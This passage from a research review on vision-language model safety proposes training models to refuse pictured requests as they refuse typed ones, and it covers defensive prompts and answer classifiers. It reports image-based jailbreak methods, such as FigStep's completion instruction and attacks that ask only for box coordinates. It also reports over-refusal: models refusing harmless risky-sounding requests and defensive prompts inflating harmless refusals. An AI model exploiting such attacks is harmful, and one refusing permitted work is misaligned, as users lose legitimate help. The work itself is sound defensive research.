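Neither project combined the two most useful features of the other work: training on a model's answers to typed requests, and testing whether the model refuses requests shown in images. Many models already refuse nearly all plainly harmful typed requests, so they could supply good answers for training without any guidance.

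### A proposed training experiment

The evidence favours training a model to respond to a pictured request as it would to the same request when typed. The experiment proposed below would test this best on models with a clear gap between the two, such as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in Li and colleagues' matched comparison. A model that already refuses nearly all pictured requests has little room to improve.

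Each request would appear typed, typeset in an image, handwritten in an image, and as a diagram. All four versions would come with the same instruction, because much of FigStep's effect came from its instruction to complete the text. The instruction would vary between sets of four, because the right response to a harmful sentence depends on what the user wants done with it.

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models by asking them to describe images containing harmful instructions. The paper's preferred response describes the picture and warns about its content without giving any harmful detail, so a flat refusal counts as a failure. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4 percent of the time. GPT-5 refused 2.8 percent of the time, but gave the preferred response in only 2.2 percent of cases. Training a model to refuse whenever it sees harmful words would lead to more failures on this test.

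Every harmful request would also need a harmless counterpart. Ren and colleagues made theirs by replacing the harmful part of a sentence with something benign. These counterparts are easy to recognize as harmless, and 17 of the 18 models refused fewer than 2 percent of them. The training should therefore also include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The loss would compare the probabilities of the possible answers y when the request is typed and when it is pictured:

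- loss = KL(p(y | typed) || p(y | pictured)) = Σ p(y | typed) × log [p(y | typed) / p(y | pictured)]

The probabilities for the typed request would come from a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not close the gap by weakening refusals of typed requests. Because nobody can add up every possible answer in practice, the developers would sample an answer to the typed request and compare the two sets of probabilities at each token. Fine-tuning on sampled answers, as Sun and colleagues did, has the same goal, because the usual training loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant when the model supplying the answers is frozen. Comparing full probabilities gives the model more information from each example.

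This example compares the harmless request "How do I stop a Python process?" with a rewording that sounds risky, "How do I kill a Python process?" The probabilities are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, there are only two possible answers, a refusal and a helpful reply.

| Request | Chance of refusal, typed | Chance of refusal, pictured | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I stop a Python process?" | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
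| "How do I kill a Python process?" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

For the second request, the loss is 0.02 × log(0.02 / 0.40) + 0.98 × log(0.98 / 0.60), or about 0.42. Training would barely change how the model handles the first request, which it already treats almost the same in both forms. It would mostly change how the model handles the second, where the model is too cautious about the picture. For a harmful request with a 0.95 chance of refusal when typed and 0.60 when pictured, the loss would be about 0.33, and training would raise the chance that the model refuses the picture. The same loss can therefore make a model stricter or more lenient, whereas training on refusals alone can only make it stricter.

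The method would also copy the teacher's mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, refused most of the harmless requests in the blank-image study even when they were typed. The developers would first have to remove refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones from the answers to typed requests, much as Shayegani and colleagues filtered theirs.

Blank-image controls would pair a typed request with an empty picture, and the model would be trained to give the same answer it gives to the typed request alone. Without these controls, a model might learn to refuse just because an image is present. Testing harmful requests together with their harmless twins would show whether training made the model better at telling them apart or only changed how readily it refuses.

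Experiments should keep at least one whole format out of training. One run could train a model on typed, typeset and handwritten requests and use diagrams only in the final test, and a second run could hold out handwriting instead. If refusals improve about as much in the held-out format as in the trained ones, the model has probably learned to connect pictured words with their meaning. If refusals improve only in the trained formats, it has probably learned separate cues for each format.

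Another version of the experiment would apply the loss to harmless text alone. This should restore many refusals if the recoding explanation is right. The task explanation predicts less improvement when the model is instructed to complete a harmful text. As an easy first test, researchers could give Sun and colleagues' distilled models harmful requests in pictures to see whether they refuse more often than the original models.

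### Safety instructions and answer checks

Developers can also add protection without retraining the model. The simplest method is an instruction in the prompt, but its effect can depend heavily on whether the request is typed or shown in an image. *Safe in Its Own Words* also tested its warning to refuse on LLaVA-CoT. The warning lowered attack success from 55.6 percent to zero for typed requests, but only from 70.1 to 51.5 percent for requests shown in images. The typed requests came without an image, which turned off the model's usual reasoning mode, and this may explain part of the difference.

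Shayegani and colleagues found that a defensive instruction worked much less well on requests for boxes than it had against flowchart attacks. Their system prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests and gave it harmless coordinates to return when it did. This raised refusals on VLSU from 9.7 to 39.5 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests for answers in words from zero to 43.7 percent, much more than their training did.

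The other method is to check the answer before the user sees it. A classifier that reads only the answer is unaffected by whether the request was typed, pictured or written in code. Azulay and colleagues tested a small classifier (0.6 billion parameters) on answers to their pictured code. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged refusals. But refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful answers, so a harder test of false alarms would use helpful answers to risky-sounding questions.

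Checking answers with a classifier protects a hosted product even when its developers don't know why an attack works. But the model itself is still just as likely to comply, and anyone who runs an open model can leave the classifier out. Azulay and colleagues recommend using such checks as an additional layer and call for safety training that includes visual attacks.

Checking only a model's answer can also miss harm when the answer contains little information. If a model responds to a harmful request with the coordinates of a box, a text classifier receives only four numbers. The model's reasoning may contain more evidence. On a set of requests that invited stereotypes about people in photographs, VisionReasoner-7B's reasoning supported refusal 64.5 percent of the time, but the model returned a location over 99 percent of the time. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) extends detection to written reasoning,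 which could catch some harmful responses whose answers look harmless on their own.
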